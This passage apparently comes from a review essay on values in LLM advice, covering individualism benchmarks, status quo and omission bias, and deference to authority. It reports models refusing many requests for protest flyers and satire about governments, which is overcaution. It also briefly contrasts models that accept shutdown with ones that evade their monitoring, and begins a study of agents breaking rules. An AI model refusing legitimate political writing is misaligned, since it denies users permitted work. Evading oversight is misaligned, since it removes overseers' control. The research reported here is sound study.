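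The ten countries were Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany, the United States and Japan. The models produced 840 replies, with no refusals. Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The study averaged their ratings and subtracted a benchmark for the user's country, taken from Wave 7 of the WVS. A positive gap is supposed to mean that the advice is more individualist than people in that country are.

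The average gap was +0.76, with GPT-5.4 at +0.92, Claude at +0.89 and Gemini at +0.46. By topic, the gap was largest for women's careers (+1.85) and arranged marriage (+1.78), followed by unhappy marriages (+1.44). It was about zero for a religious event that clashed with a career opportunity, and slightly negative for challenging a manager (−0.26). By country, Nigeria had the largest gap (+1.85). Japan had the only negative gap (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to old stereotypes of a hierarchical, group-minded Japan in the models' training data.

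To calculate a benchmark, the study takes a country's average answer to a survey question and stretches it onto a scale from 1 to 5. If the answers run from *a* to *b* and the average is *x*, the benchmark is

1 + 4(*x* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

An average of 2.5 on a four-point question becomes 1 + 4 × 1.5/3 = 3 on a five-point scale. The study illustrates the gap with the dilemma of the newly married woman in India, subtracting a benchmark of 2.08 from a rating of 3.9 to get +1.82. But 2.08 is India's average over all five survey questions in the study. For this dilemma in India, the study lists a benchmark of 1.00, which would make the gap +2.90.

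### Survey questions that don't match the dilemmas

The larger problem is that it's unclear which five questions the study used. The study identifies each by number and label, but four of the five labels don't match the questions with those numbers in the World Values Survey questionnaire.

| Dilemmas | Label in the study | Survey question with that number |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a degree the parents chose; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor | Authority (Q71) | Confidence in the government |
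| A woman's career after marriage | Gender (Q75) | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage | Divorce (Q45) | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| Eldest child abroad; reporting a relative's wrongdoing | Obedience (Q31) | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Seeing a therapist; religious event or career | Religion (Q6) | Importance of religion in life |

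The benchmarks suggest that the numbers are not misprints. Germany's benchmark on "gender" is 2.09 and Nigeria's is 2.40, which would make Germans more traditional than Nigerians about women's careers. The same figures would be unremarkable as a measure of confidence in universities. China has the lowest possible benchmark on "authority" and Mexico the highest. Mexico's benchmark apparently reflects how little confidence Mexicans have in their government, but it is used as a measure of their willingness to defy their parents.

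The questionnaire includes a statement that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents (Q38). The study didn't use it, although it matches the eldest child's dilemma almost exactly.

Jeripity Venkata says that a benchmark of 1.00 or 5.00 means that a country's average is at the very end of the answer scale, but India could then score 1.00 on universities only if every Indian respondent had chosen the same extreme answer. More likely, the scores were stretched so that the lowest country average became 1 and the highest became 5. A benchmark of 5 would then mean only that a country had the highest average of the countries compared, whereas a rating of 5 means that a judge model found a reply strongly individualist. The difference between the two numbers therefore has no clear meaning.

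### What produces the gaps in Nigeria and Japan

Even with perfect survey questions, giving everyone the same advice would produce a large gap in some countries and a negative one in others. The study's overall scores for Nigeria and Japan are 1.94 and 4.07. Adding back the published gaps gives advice scores of 3.79 (1.94 + 1.85) for Nigerians and 3.64 (4.07 − 0.43) for the Japanese, so the advice was nearly the same.

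This is only approximate, because the study calculates each gap from the benchmark for the particular dilemma. The table below compares the average of those benchmarks over the ten dilemmas with the average ratings of the advice. The resulting gaps closely match the published ones. The last column shows what the gap would be if every reply in every country had been rated 3.8, about the overall average.

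| Country | Benchmark | Rating of advice | Gap | Gap if all advice scored 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 3.91 | +1.86 | +1.75 |
| Russia | 2.76 | 3.96 | +1.19 | +1.04 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.65 | +1.15 | +1.30 |
| Brazil | 3.24 | 4.13 | +0.89 | +0.56 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.04 | +0.82 | +1.58 |
| Germany | 3.51 | 4.22 | +0.70 | +0.29 |
| United States | 3.58 | 4.23 | +0.65 | +0.22 |
| South Korea | 3.34 | 3.87 | +0.54 | +0.46 |
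| Mexico | 3.52 | 3.69 | +0.17 | +0.28 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.68 | −0.43 | −0.31 |

About nine-tenths of the difference between Nigeria's gap and Japan's comes from the benchmarks, and the rest comes from the advice. A model that did not adjust its advice for Japan would still have produced most of the Japan reversal.

Jeripity Venkata checked the reversal by leaving out the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, and the reversal grew slightly, to −0.48. But Japan's benchmark still averages 4.00 on the other seven dilemmas, so this check can't rule out the simpler explanation.

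Some evidence suggests that models treat Japanese users differently. When the dilemma was in English and named the user's country, advice for Japanese users scored 3.50 and advice for Germans scored 4.40. Whether this reflects a stereotype depends on how individualism is defined. Harris reports that Japan and the United States are only 2.2 points apart on the 100-point index from Akaliyski's team, so by that measure Japanese and American users should get much the same advice. On the responsibilism scale, East Asians recognize stronger duties to their families than Westerners do, so somewhat more family-minded advice would suit them.

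The advice for Indians averaged 3.04, almost exactly the midpoint and by far the lowest of the ten countries. If the ratings are right, the models adapted more to India than to any other country. The study presents India and Nigeria as the countries where the models' advice conflicts most with local values, but Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India.

Nigeria's gap is also slightly inflated. A third of the replies for Nigeria tested language alone, and because the study used English for Nigeria, nothing in those prompts indicated that the user was Nigerian. Those replies averaged 4.17, while replies to prompts that named the country averaged about 3.78. Counting only the replies to prompts that named the country would lower Nigeria's gap to roughly +1.7.

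### The ratings without the benchmarks

The ratings are still informative without the benchmarks. Advice for every country except India scored well above the midpoint of 3, so the judge models rated it as individualist by their own standard of balance. The ratings also differ by topic. Adding each topic's average benchmark back to its gap gives scores of about 4.3 for advice on women's careers, 4.2 for arranged marriage, 3.9 for unhappy marriages, 3.2 for the religious event and 3.1 for the manager. Advice about the manager is therefore close to neutral, and it looks deferential only when compared with a benchmark about confidence in government.

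The two judges' scores correlated at 0.575, so either judge's scores account for only about a third of the variation in the other's (0.575² ≈ 0.33). Random disagreement mostly averages out over 840 replies, but a shared bias would not, and Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that both judges may have the same individualist lean as the models they rated.

The judges also saw the reply and the user's country, but not the dilemma. Their instructions didn't define individualism. Knowing the country seems to have had little effect on their ratings, though only one case allows a check. The judges rated replies to the same English prompts, which named no country, at 4.17 when told the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when told the user was American.

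Each judge also scored autonomy and family separately, but the study analyzes only DeepSeek-V3's scores. Autonomy averaged about 4.6, the strongest result in the study and higher than the score for individualism. This would make sense if the models nearly always tell users that the decision is theirs, even when recommending a compromise with the family. The family score averaged 2.77, but its meaning is unclear. The study interprets it as giving family obligation little weight, but the judges' instructions explain only that 1 is collectivist and 5 is individualist. On that scale, 2.77 would lean slightly toward the family.

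Some of the dilemmas don't test individualism at all. Four of the ten don't really set a person's own goals against family duty:

- The user with a year of severe anxiety has a doctor's recommendation to see a therapist, so advising therapy may just be sensible medical advice.
- Reporting a relative who is harming outsiders puts strangers ahead of the family, and the user gains nothing from it.
- The dilemmas about the manager and the doctor are about authority.

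The highest-scoring dilemma is about a newly married woman whose family wants her to quit her job. Models may advise her to keep it because they favor her goals over her family's, or because nobody asked her husband to give up his. The study could have separated these explanations by including a husband whose wife and parents want him to quit.

The wording of the dilemmas may also push models toward the user's side. The student who wants to leave a degree feels "suffocated every day", while the parents' position is described more calmly. People write this way when they ask for advice, so the effect on real users could be similar, but the dilemmas are less balanced than the study suggests. Siding with users also doesn't always mean advising them to break away. In other tests, models favor personal growth over connection but tend not to advise leaving a partner.

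### Language and stated country

The study's best feature is that it separates the language of a question from the country the user names. It used four versions of each dilemma:

1. English, with no country (tested only once, as the American baseline)
2. the country's own language, with no country named
3. the country's own language, with a sentence such as "I am from India"
4. English, with the same sentence

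Average ratings were 4.23, 3.94, 3.74 and 3.71. Naming a country in an English prompt lowered the rating by about half a point. The last two versions, which differ only in language, had almost identical averages.

That near-tie combines opposite effects from two models. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. These effects are small, and correcting for testing three models would leave Claude's borderline and Gemini's not significant. Machine translation could also account for some of the effects, since Jeripity Venkata used Google Translate without having speakers check the translations.

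### Nordic answers with communal reasons

Rahman and Salam had models choose between cultures instead of using a benchmark. They started with GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership that sorts 62 societies into ten clusters, such as Nordic Europe, Southern Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa. For each of 2,182 dilemmas, OpenAI's o3 model wrote ten one-sentence answers, one for each cluster, without mentioning the culture. Human reviewers checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its own cluster. Seventeen other models then picked one answer and gave a reason. The order of the answers varied, and a model choosing at random would pick each cluster's answer 10 percent of the time.

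All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often. They chose it 20.2 percent of the time on average, about twice the rate expected by chance, with rates from 16.1 percent for Cohere's Command R to 30.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Nordic answers were most common in dilemmas about family, at 23.9 percent.

Answers for English-speaking countries got 11.3 percent, slightly less than those for Sub-Saharan Africa (11.5 percent). One would expect the English-speaking countries to do better if the models simply preferred individualism. Answers for the Middle East and North Africa got 5.8 percent and those for Eastern Europe 5.6 percent. Rahman and Salam describe the Nordic answers as egalitarian and consensus-driven, the African ones as collectivist without much hierarchy, and the two lowest-scoring groups as more hierarchical or more devoted to the in-group. The models may therefore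 disfavor hierarchy more than collectivism.

The models' reasons were more communal than individualist. They cited in-group collectivism, meaning loyalty and solidarity within a family or organization, in 38.2 percent of their explanations, more than any other GLOBE dimension. High performance was second, at 37.1 percent. Equality between men and women appeared in only 5.7 percent, although the answers they favored most came from a part of the world known for it.

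These reasons are weaker evidence than the choices. A model can produce a communal explanation for almost any answer, and Rahman and Salam don't report which reasons went with which choices. Four-fifths of the choices were not Nordic, so much of the talk of solidarity may have come with answers from more collectivist clusters. The "Nordic" answers are also o3's version of Nordic advice, written in English. The models may have chosen them because they sounded moderate and constructive, as a lot of assistant writing does.

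Still, the two studies together show that "individualist" is too simple a description. It fits what the models tend to recommend on marriage and women's careers, but not their preference for egalitarian and consensus-seeking answers over Anglo ones, or the reasons they give. For example, a model might advise a woman to keep her job because a happier wife makes for a stronger family. A judge would call that reply individualist based on the recommendation, but might not based on the reason.

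That mixture resembles the answers of Americans in Talhelm's research, who rated relationships highly but recognized fewer binding duties. Neither study gave models the responsibilism scale, so the resemblance is only a guess. A direct test would use dilemmas in which duty and warmth conflict, such as when a father who was cold to his son now needs him at home.

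## Whether models favor novelty and disruption

Advice can put the user first without favoring anything new. The most individualist replies in Jeripity Venkata's study went to a newly married woman whose family wants her to quit her job. A model that tells her to keep the job is advising against a change that her family wants.

Novelty-seeking also covers several traits that people often have separately. Curiosity is a wish to learn and to think things through for oneself. A taste for excitement is a wish for variety and some risk. Approval of a social change, such as same-sex marriage, can come from a belief that the new arrangement is fairer rather than from a liking for new things. Disruption usually involves a willingness to recommend breaking an existing arrangement, such as by leaving a husband, quitting a firm or repealing a law. A retired judge might read physics every evening, dread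 travel, vote for same-sex marriage and tell his nephews to keep their jobs. He is curious and approves of a large social change, but most people wouldn't call him disruptive.

Whether a view favors social change also depends on what has already changed. When Claude Sonnet 4 answers that homosexuality is fully justifiable, it agrees with prevailing opinion in Denmark but not in Pakistan. A person can also approve of every reform of the past fifty years and still resist the next one. High self-expression scores on the WVS map therefore don't show that a model favors further change. Better evidence comes from tests in which a model weighs novelty against other values, advises someone whether to stay or leave, or judges the same policy both as a proposal and as an existing rule.

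### Independent thought without excitement

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured Schwartz's ten values with replies to real questions. They collected 104 questions in equal numbers from four sources: two archives of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the newspaper advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each question, 520 in all.

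The researchers then recruited 681 people, who rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and filled in one of Schwartz's questionnaires. About 46 people rated each reply. A reply became a test item for tradition if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with how much the raters cared about tradition. 44 models then rated the same replies. A model's score for a value is its average rating of that value's items minus its average rating of all the items, so a score of zero means the model gives the value average priority.

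Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition. Scores on the other four values, which include stimulation and conformity, were roughly neutral.

The models favored only some of the values in each of Schwartz's opposing groups. Within openness to change, they favored self-direction but not stimulation. Within conservation, they favored security but gave tradition little weight.

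The models' low tradition score is also less distinctive than it looks. Schwartz found that people in most societies also rank benevolence and self-direction near the top and tradition and power near the bottom. Han and colleagues give no human baseline for the models' default scores.

Personality tests that report only the broad trait of openness to experience can't separate curiosity from excitement either, because that trait combines curiosity and imagination with a liking for variety. A model could score high on it by endorsing statements about ideas and art, and still advise every user to stay in their current job.

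Some of the test items in *Value Portrait* look odd. One reply advises a lonely person to contact family, old friends or colleagues. People who valued achievement agreed with it more (a correlation of 0.49), and people who valued tradition agreed with it less (−0.40). Traditional people have no obvious reason to object to calling their relatives, and chance is a plausible explanation. Han and colleagues calculated 5,200 correlations between 520 replies and ten values, and 549 met their threshold for strength. Even if the replies had no real connection with the values, about 5 percent of the correlations, or 260, would have passed the usual test of significance. Up to half of the 549 could therefore be noise.

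Noise of this kind would mostly pull scores toward neutral, so the high score for security and the low one for tradition are probably real, especially since Han and colleagues note that two earlier studies found similar patterns. The neutral score for stimulation is less certain, both because of this noise and because smaller models gave similar scores to every value, which would also pull an average toward neutral.

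### Growth against connection

The best evidence for a preference for novelty comes from Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?* They used 5,728 dilemmas posted on four Reddit forums, which covered careers, friendship, advice for men, and advice for women. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town.

GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, which in that case was fulfillment for moving and stability for staying. This produced 2,288 different values, which the researchers grouped into four:

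- *Exploration & Growth* (autonomy, novelty and personal development)
- *Security & Stability* (safety and predictability)
- *Achievement & Impact* (competence and success)
- *Benevolence & Connection* (care, loyalty and commitment)

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had to pick one option in each dilemma without explaining why. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5 percent of the choices unchanged.

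To score the values, Chen and colleagues calculated how often each one beat each of the other three. If growth conflicts with security in 100 dilemmas and a model picks the growth option in 60 of them, growth has a winning rate of 0.6 against security. The overall score for growth is the average of its three winning rates:

R(growth) = ⅓ × [R(growth over security) + R(growth over achievement) + R(growth over benevolence)]

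Benevolence had the lowest overall score in all three models. Growth scored significantly higher than security in all three, but not significantly higher than achievement in any. Growth also scored higher than benevolence in every forum, and the difference was significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and forum, all except DeepSeek on the men's forum.

An overall score doesn't show which of two values wins when they are compared directly. Suppose growth beat security 70 percent of the time, achievement 60 percent and benevolence 45 percent, while benevolence beat security 35 percent of the time and achievement 40 percent. Growth would average 58 percent and benevolence 43 percent, even though benevolence beat growth 55 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues tested the difference between overall scores, so they found that growth does better in general, which is a little weaker than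 their title suggests.

The category is also too broad to isolate novelty. The growth option could be a year of backpacking or an evening course in accounting, so a model that picks growth over stability may not be recommending much disruption. Options in other categories can also break an arrangement. On the forums about friendship, men and women, the most common conflicts set security against respect, connection or commitment, and security there includes protecting one's own well-being. A model that picks security over commitment may therefore be advising someone to end a friendship with someone cruel.

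The study also has no human comparison group. If the people on these forums would have picked growth just as often, the models don't favor it any more than those people do. The way people describe their choices could also affect the results. Someone who asks strangers whether to stay loyal to a friend has probably begun to doubt that the friend deserves it, so the loyal option may look worse in these posts than it would in life.

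### Staying or leaving

Models look much more cautious when they give open-ended answers. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) gave four models 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum and compared their replies with the highest-voted suitable human comment on each post. He calculated a "leave ratio" from lists of words and phrases about leaving and staying, where a higher number means more talk of leaving.

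He also picked out 153 posts where at least 70 percent of the suitable comments used language about leaving. Many of these posts involved controlling partners, infidelity or threats to someone's safety.

| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 clearest posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top human comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
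| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

On the clearest posts, the four models average 0.46, about half the figure for the top comments.

One woman wrote that her husband monitors her phone, criticizes her friendships and times her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counseling. Models also urged users to consider the partner's point of view more often than commenters did (32 times as often for Ministral and 10 times as often for GPT-4.1-nano). This advice is neither disruptive nor very individualist, whereas advice on unhappy marriages received fairly individualist ratings in Jeripity Venkata's study. The two findings can both hold, because a reply can focus on a wife's feelings and tell her what she deserves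 without telling her to leave.

Failure to recognize harm doesn't fully explain the models' caution. When van Nuenen asked the four models to label the problem in each post, all four labeled it harmful in 891 posts. Their average leave ratio on those posts was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the top comments. The models' average was 0.28 on posts where none of them labeled the problem harmful.

van Nuenen argues that the gap is widest where the forum is most certain, which is the opposite of what sensible caution would produce. That is true of the difference between the numbers, which grows from about 0.28 on all posts to 0.41 on the clearest ones. But the proportion hardly changes: the models' average is 51 percent of the human figure on all posts and 53 percent on the clearest. The models did talk more about leaving when the case was clearer. And the human figure for the 153 posts is high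 partly by construction, because he chose them for how much the commenters talked about leaving.

Word lists are a crude measure, since a long reply that discusses both options could score low and still recommend leaving. To check them, two people compared 50 pairs of human and model replies. In the 20 pairs where both saw a clear difference, they always agreed on which reply leaned more toward leaving. This shows that readers can recognize the contrast, but not that the word lists measure it accurately.

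The choice of models and forum probably makes the contrast larger than it would be elsewhere. The models were cheap, widely used ones, not their developers' best, and they differed a lot. DeepSeek, for example, told a woman whose boyfriend expected her to cook, clean and travel 70 miles to see him to "RUN." The forum's commenters are famous for telling people to break up, and its voting system rewards blunt verdicts. Van Nuenen treats the forum as an extreme case, not a standard for good advice. A woman's sister or priest might also suggest talking to her husband first. The study therefore shows that models are less disruptive than these commenters, but it doesn't show how they compare with people in general.

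In a test with 500 posts, van Nuenen told the models to answer as a commenter on the forum, which closed 38 percent of the gap in recommendations to leave. Their caution is therefore partly a default rather than an inability to give such advice. He suggests safety training as one possible cause.

These results need not contradict those of Chen and colleagues, even though the two studies used closely related models from DeepSeek and Google. A model that must choose between the city and the small town can't suggest a trial visit, but it can when it writes a free-form reply, and many users will get a reply of that kind. The subject also matters, since growth won more often on the career forum than on the women's forum, where security did better. Models could easily favor growth in career advice and still be reluctant to recommend ending a relationship.

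### The same policy as a proposal and as an existing rule

Novelty is hard to isolate in questions about jobs and marriages, because the new option differs from the old one in many other ways. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo avoided this problem by changing only which option was the current one. Their 2026 paper in *Environmental Research Communications*, *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, tests whether models favor an option because it is already in place, a tendency called *status quo bias*.

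ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of prompts about pausing wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1 percent. In one prompt, a political staffer asks whether to introduce the pause, and the chatbot advises against it. In the other, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

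The policy test had 24 basic scenarios, which combined four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three roles for the user and two ways of phrasing the question. Each scenario ran twice with the trade-off set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, once with the plan as a new initiative and once with it already in force. That made 4,800 prompts for each model and 28,800 replies from six models. Another AI model classified each reply as favoring going ahead with the plan, favoring backing out, or unclear, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

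About 70 percent of the replies favored going ahead with plans already in force, but only about 34 percent did when the same plans were presented as new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2 percent of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

The paper also reports an odds ratio of 7.5, which is harder to interpret. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The raw rates give

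(0.70 / 0.30) ÷ (0.34 / 0.66) ≈ 2.33 ÷ 0.515 ≈ 4.5

Wynes's team got a higher figure, likely because it estimated the effect of the framing within scenarios of similar appeal. A plan that sacrifices 1 percent of emissions savings is presumably much easier to accept than one that sacrifices 90 percent. Mixing easy and hard cases shrinks the odds ratio, even if the effect is equally strong in both. The invented figures below show how.

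| Scenarios | Go ahead if new | Go ahead if existing | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard half | 12.0% | 50.6% | 7.5 |
| Easy half | 56.0% | 90.5% | 7.5 |
| Both halves together | 34.0% | 70.5% | 4.6 |

The treatment of unclear replies could also contribute, because dropping them would change the odds by limiting the comparison to going ahead and backing out.

The models were about twice as likely to favor an existing plan (70/34 ≈ 2.1), which is a large effect for a change that leaves the trade-off itself the same. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) says, in almost these words, that they were 7.5 times as likely, but neither figure means that.

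A preference for existing policies is sometimes justified. People may have adapted to a rule, and its survival is some evidence that it works, so a human adviser who knew nothing else might reasonably want a stronger case for repealing it than for keeping it. This preference is the opposite of a preference for disruption, and it has no fixed political direction. A model with it would recommend keeping a bird protection rule in a country that has one and advise against the same rule in a country that doesn't. The same preference could therefore make its advice sound progressive in Sweden and cautious elsewhere.

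Wynes's team found weaker results on household decisions, with no strong sign of status quo bias in either recipes or home heating. The models suggested vegetarian or vegan dishes in 40 percent of recipes and heat pumps in 21 percent of replies about home heating. This may be partly because a recipe request involves no existing arrangement to keep. A chatbot that repeated what most people cook would presumably have suggested meat more often.

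The results for cars were mixed. The models were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, a finding the team regards as tentative. Such a user may well have a charger at home, so this could just be good advice. According to University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the models also recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where they sell very well, than to users in Canada. In both countries, though, the models recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them. This lag may come from the training data rather than a preference for old technology, since a model trained on text from earlier years would tend to describe the market of those years. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) mentions a similar concern, that models trained mainly on historical data underrepresent transformative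 approaches to environmental problems.

An earlier study found the same caution in open-ended answers. Chatbots proposed mostly incremental solutions to environmental problems, put most of the responsibility on governments, and said little about businesses and investors, according to The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*.

People have status quo bias too. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) describes an Irish experiment in which a nationally representative sample rated a town layout that favored walking and cycling over driving. People who read that the layout was planned rated it lower than people who read that it already existed. The 70 and 34 percent figures show that chatbots have the bias, but not whether it is stronger than it would be in people answering the same questions.

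*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) adapted a classic experiment by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser. Models playing 24 people chose among four ways of dividing a budget. The prompt described one of these as the current division. Every model favored it, though GPT-4o did so less than the others. Since the models were imitating people, this is better evidence of what they have learned about human behavior than of their own defaults.

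### A preference for doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with humans on *omission bias*, a preference for inaction over action. Omission bias usually favors the same choice as status quo bias, but not always. For example, if a law will expire next month unless parliament renews it, status quo bias favors renewing it, while omission bias favors letting it lapse.

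In their first study, Cheung and colleagues compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some dilemmas set a person's own interest against the good of a group, while others, the moral dilemmas, set the overall benefits of an action against a moral rule. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than the Americans did. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, this happened whether or not the action broke a moral rule. For example, the models were more likely than people to advise against legalizing a controversial practice that would benefit public health.

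A second study, with 490 participants, found the same bias and one other. Cheung and colleagues rephrased questions so that the meanings of "yes" and "no" were swapped while the physical action stayed the same. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to both phrasings, but people did not. Such a model may answer "no" both when someone asks whether to leave a job and when she asks whether to stay, so its advice can depend on the wording.

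A habit of answering "no" could also produce some of what looks like status quo bias. In the turbine example, "no" preserves existing conditions whether the question is about introducing the pause or repealing it. Wynes's team used two phrasings of each scenario, which may have reduced this problem. Asking whether to *keep* the pause would test for it directly, since a model that prefers existing rules would answer "yes" and a model that merely favors "no" would not.

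When a dilemma set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought, the models were more altruistic than the Americans. They readily recommended that someone give up a comfort for the neighbors' sake. They were more hesitant when an action would help some people but also do moral harm, as many disruptive choices do.

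## Which authorities models question and which they defer to

A model can give cautious advice without deferring to authority. It might tell the eldest daughter to stay at home because moving abroad is risky, and give no weight to her father's instruction to stay.

*Deference* means giving weight to a directive because of who issued it. In principle it is easy to measure:

deference to a source = share of replies that favor an action when the source orders it − share that favor it when nobody does

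Suppose 30 percent of replies advise the daughter to stay when her father has no opinion, and 45 percent do when he orders her to stay. Deference to the father is then the difference, 15 percentage points.

Such a comparison has to hold constant the daughter's other reasons for obeying her father. She might stay because she agrees that her mother needs her, because he threatens to disinherit her, or because he is a nurse and she trusts his expertise on how fast her mother is declining.

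A model's own obedience is different from the obedience it recommends to people. A model could let its developer correct it or shut it down and still advise a nurse to report her hospital, while another could tell every employee to obey the boss and evade its own monitoring. Training for one trait might still affect the other. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes a model trained on examples of subordinate behavior. It explicitly disagreed with statements in favor of deferring to authorities about 5 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for the model it came from. But its overall score for deferring to authorities fell, and it gave many ambiguous answers on every subject, so it had apparently learned to hedge rather than to endorse authority.

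### How wrong is disobedience?

The broadest evidence on authority comes from research using moral foundations theory. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 116 short descriptions of someone misbehaving and asked them to rate how wrong each act was from 0 to 4. A sample of Americans had rated the same descriptions for an earlier study.

The models ranked the acts in roughly the same order as the Americans. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity more leniently. The gap was largest for loyalty, and for almost every developer it grew as models became more capable. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train for directly. One loyalty item describes an employee joking with competitors about how badly his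 company did last year, which is disloyal but may be truthful.

People can also rank authority below care, so that ranking alone doesn't distinguish a model from people. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), Norwegian respondents scored loyalty, authority and purity 5 to 7 points lower than care and fairness, on a scale from 6 to 36. *LLM Ethics Benchmark* (2025) compares models with people directly, and gives five models authority scores between 70.2 and 85.2, compared with 87.3 for humans. But it calls these scores "performance", so a low score may reflect poor reasoning about authority rather than little respect for it.

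In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), models explained that authority is valuable when it is legitimate and dangerous when obedience suppresses independent judgment. These statements may not reliably predict how models judge particular cases, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found gaps between such judgments and models' abstract principles.

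*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from the United States, China, Europe and Russia with 15 questionnaires on authoritarianism. The questionnaires covered submission to authority, attachment to traditional norms, and support for aggression that authorities approve. Every model agreed with a substantial share of the authoritarian statements, and agreement with traditional norms was widespread. The models expressed authoritarian views much less often in realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics.

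But Einwiller and colleagues treat zero agreement with authoritarian statements as the ideal, and most people would look somewhat authoritarian by that standard too. In *The Ethics Engine* (2025), GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok scored about half as high as typical people on right-wing authoritarianism when they weren't given a persona. The two studies used different models and questions, but their results are compatible. Models accept some authoritarian statements, though probably fewer than people do.

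### Parents and religion

One item in Kirgis's survey describes a girl who ignores her father's orders by taking the car after her curfew. Her situation only partly resembles the eldest daughter's, because she is presumably a minor and her drive might be dangerous regardless of her father's orders. Kirgis reports averages for authority as a whole, so the lenient average may not apply to this item.

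Jeripity Venkata's family dilemmas involve adults, and the models mostly sided with the user. They could have been giving more weight to the user's wishes rather than giving little weight to parental commands. Testing this would require a version of each dilemma in which the parents have no opinion.

The evidence on religious authority is weaker still. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) notes that religious people tend to put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, so the models' lenient ratings place them further from religious people than from others. But one of the purity items concerns a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it, and someone could find that appalling without deferring to religious leaders.

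### The state

In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested how ten models treat governments. It compared five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers asked the models in English, from Australia, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions.

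The models refused 34 percent of these requests for the restrictive group and 14 percent for the permissive one. When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. The difference in refusals doesn't show that models are more critical of Western leaders than of autocrats, because a refusal to write a flyer isn't a favorable opinion, and three of the five permissive places are Chile, Japan and Taiwan.

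They were also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to join a protest against the restrictive ones. The reasoning behind 57 percent of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent of the equivalent answers about permissive governments. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government, yet it advised against protesting in all five restrictive places. This looks more like fear of punishment on the user's behalf than deference. (A model's stated reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it gave an answer, as the Oversight Board warns.)

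Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 percent of the requests for critical material about permissive places and 59 percent of those about restrictive ones, while Grok 4 Fast refused none. The study's text and one of its tables give conflicting figures for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, apparently because of swapped labels, but the overall averages don't depend on the labels.

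Respect for local law can't explain all of this. Taiwan doesn't punish such criticism, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other permissive places, and political sensitivity is a more likely explanation. Both DeepSeek models always answered that there were no good reasons to protest against Chinese authorities, which could reflect Chinese state influence on their training. A model can also reject a form of government in principle, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with army rule in Pourdavood's survey, but be unwilling to help someone protest against a particular ruler.

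### Law and employers

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested models in a situation where the law conflicted with their employer's interests. Twelve models played a company's purchasing assistant. Their instructions told them to keep costs down and deliveries fast, and also included a state environmental regulation. The cheapest supplier with the environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800.

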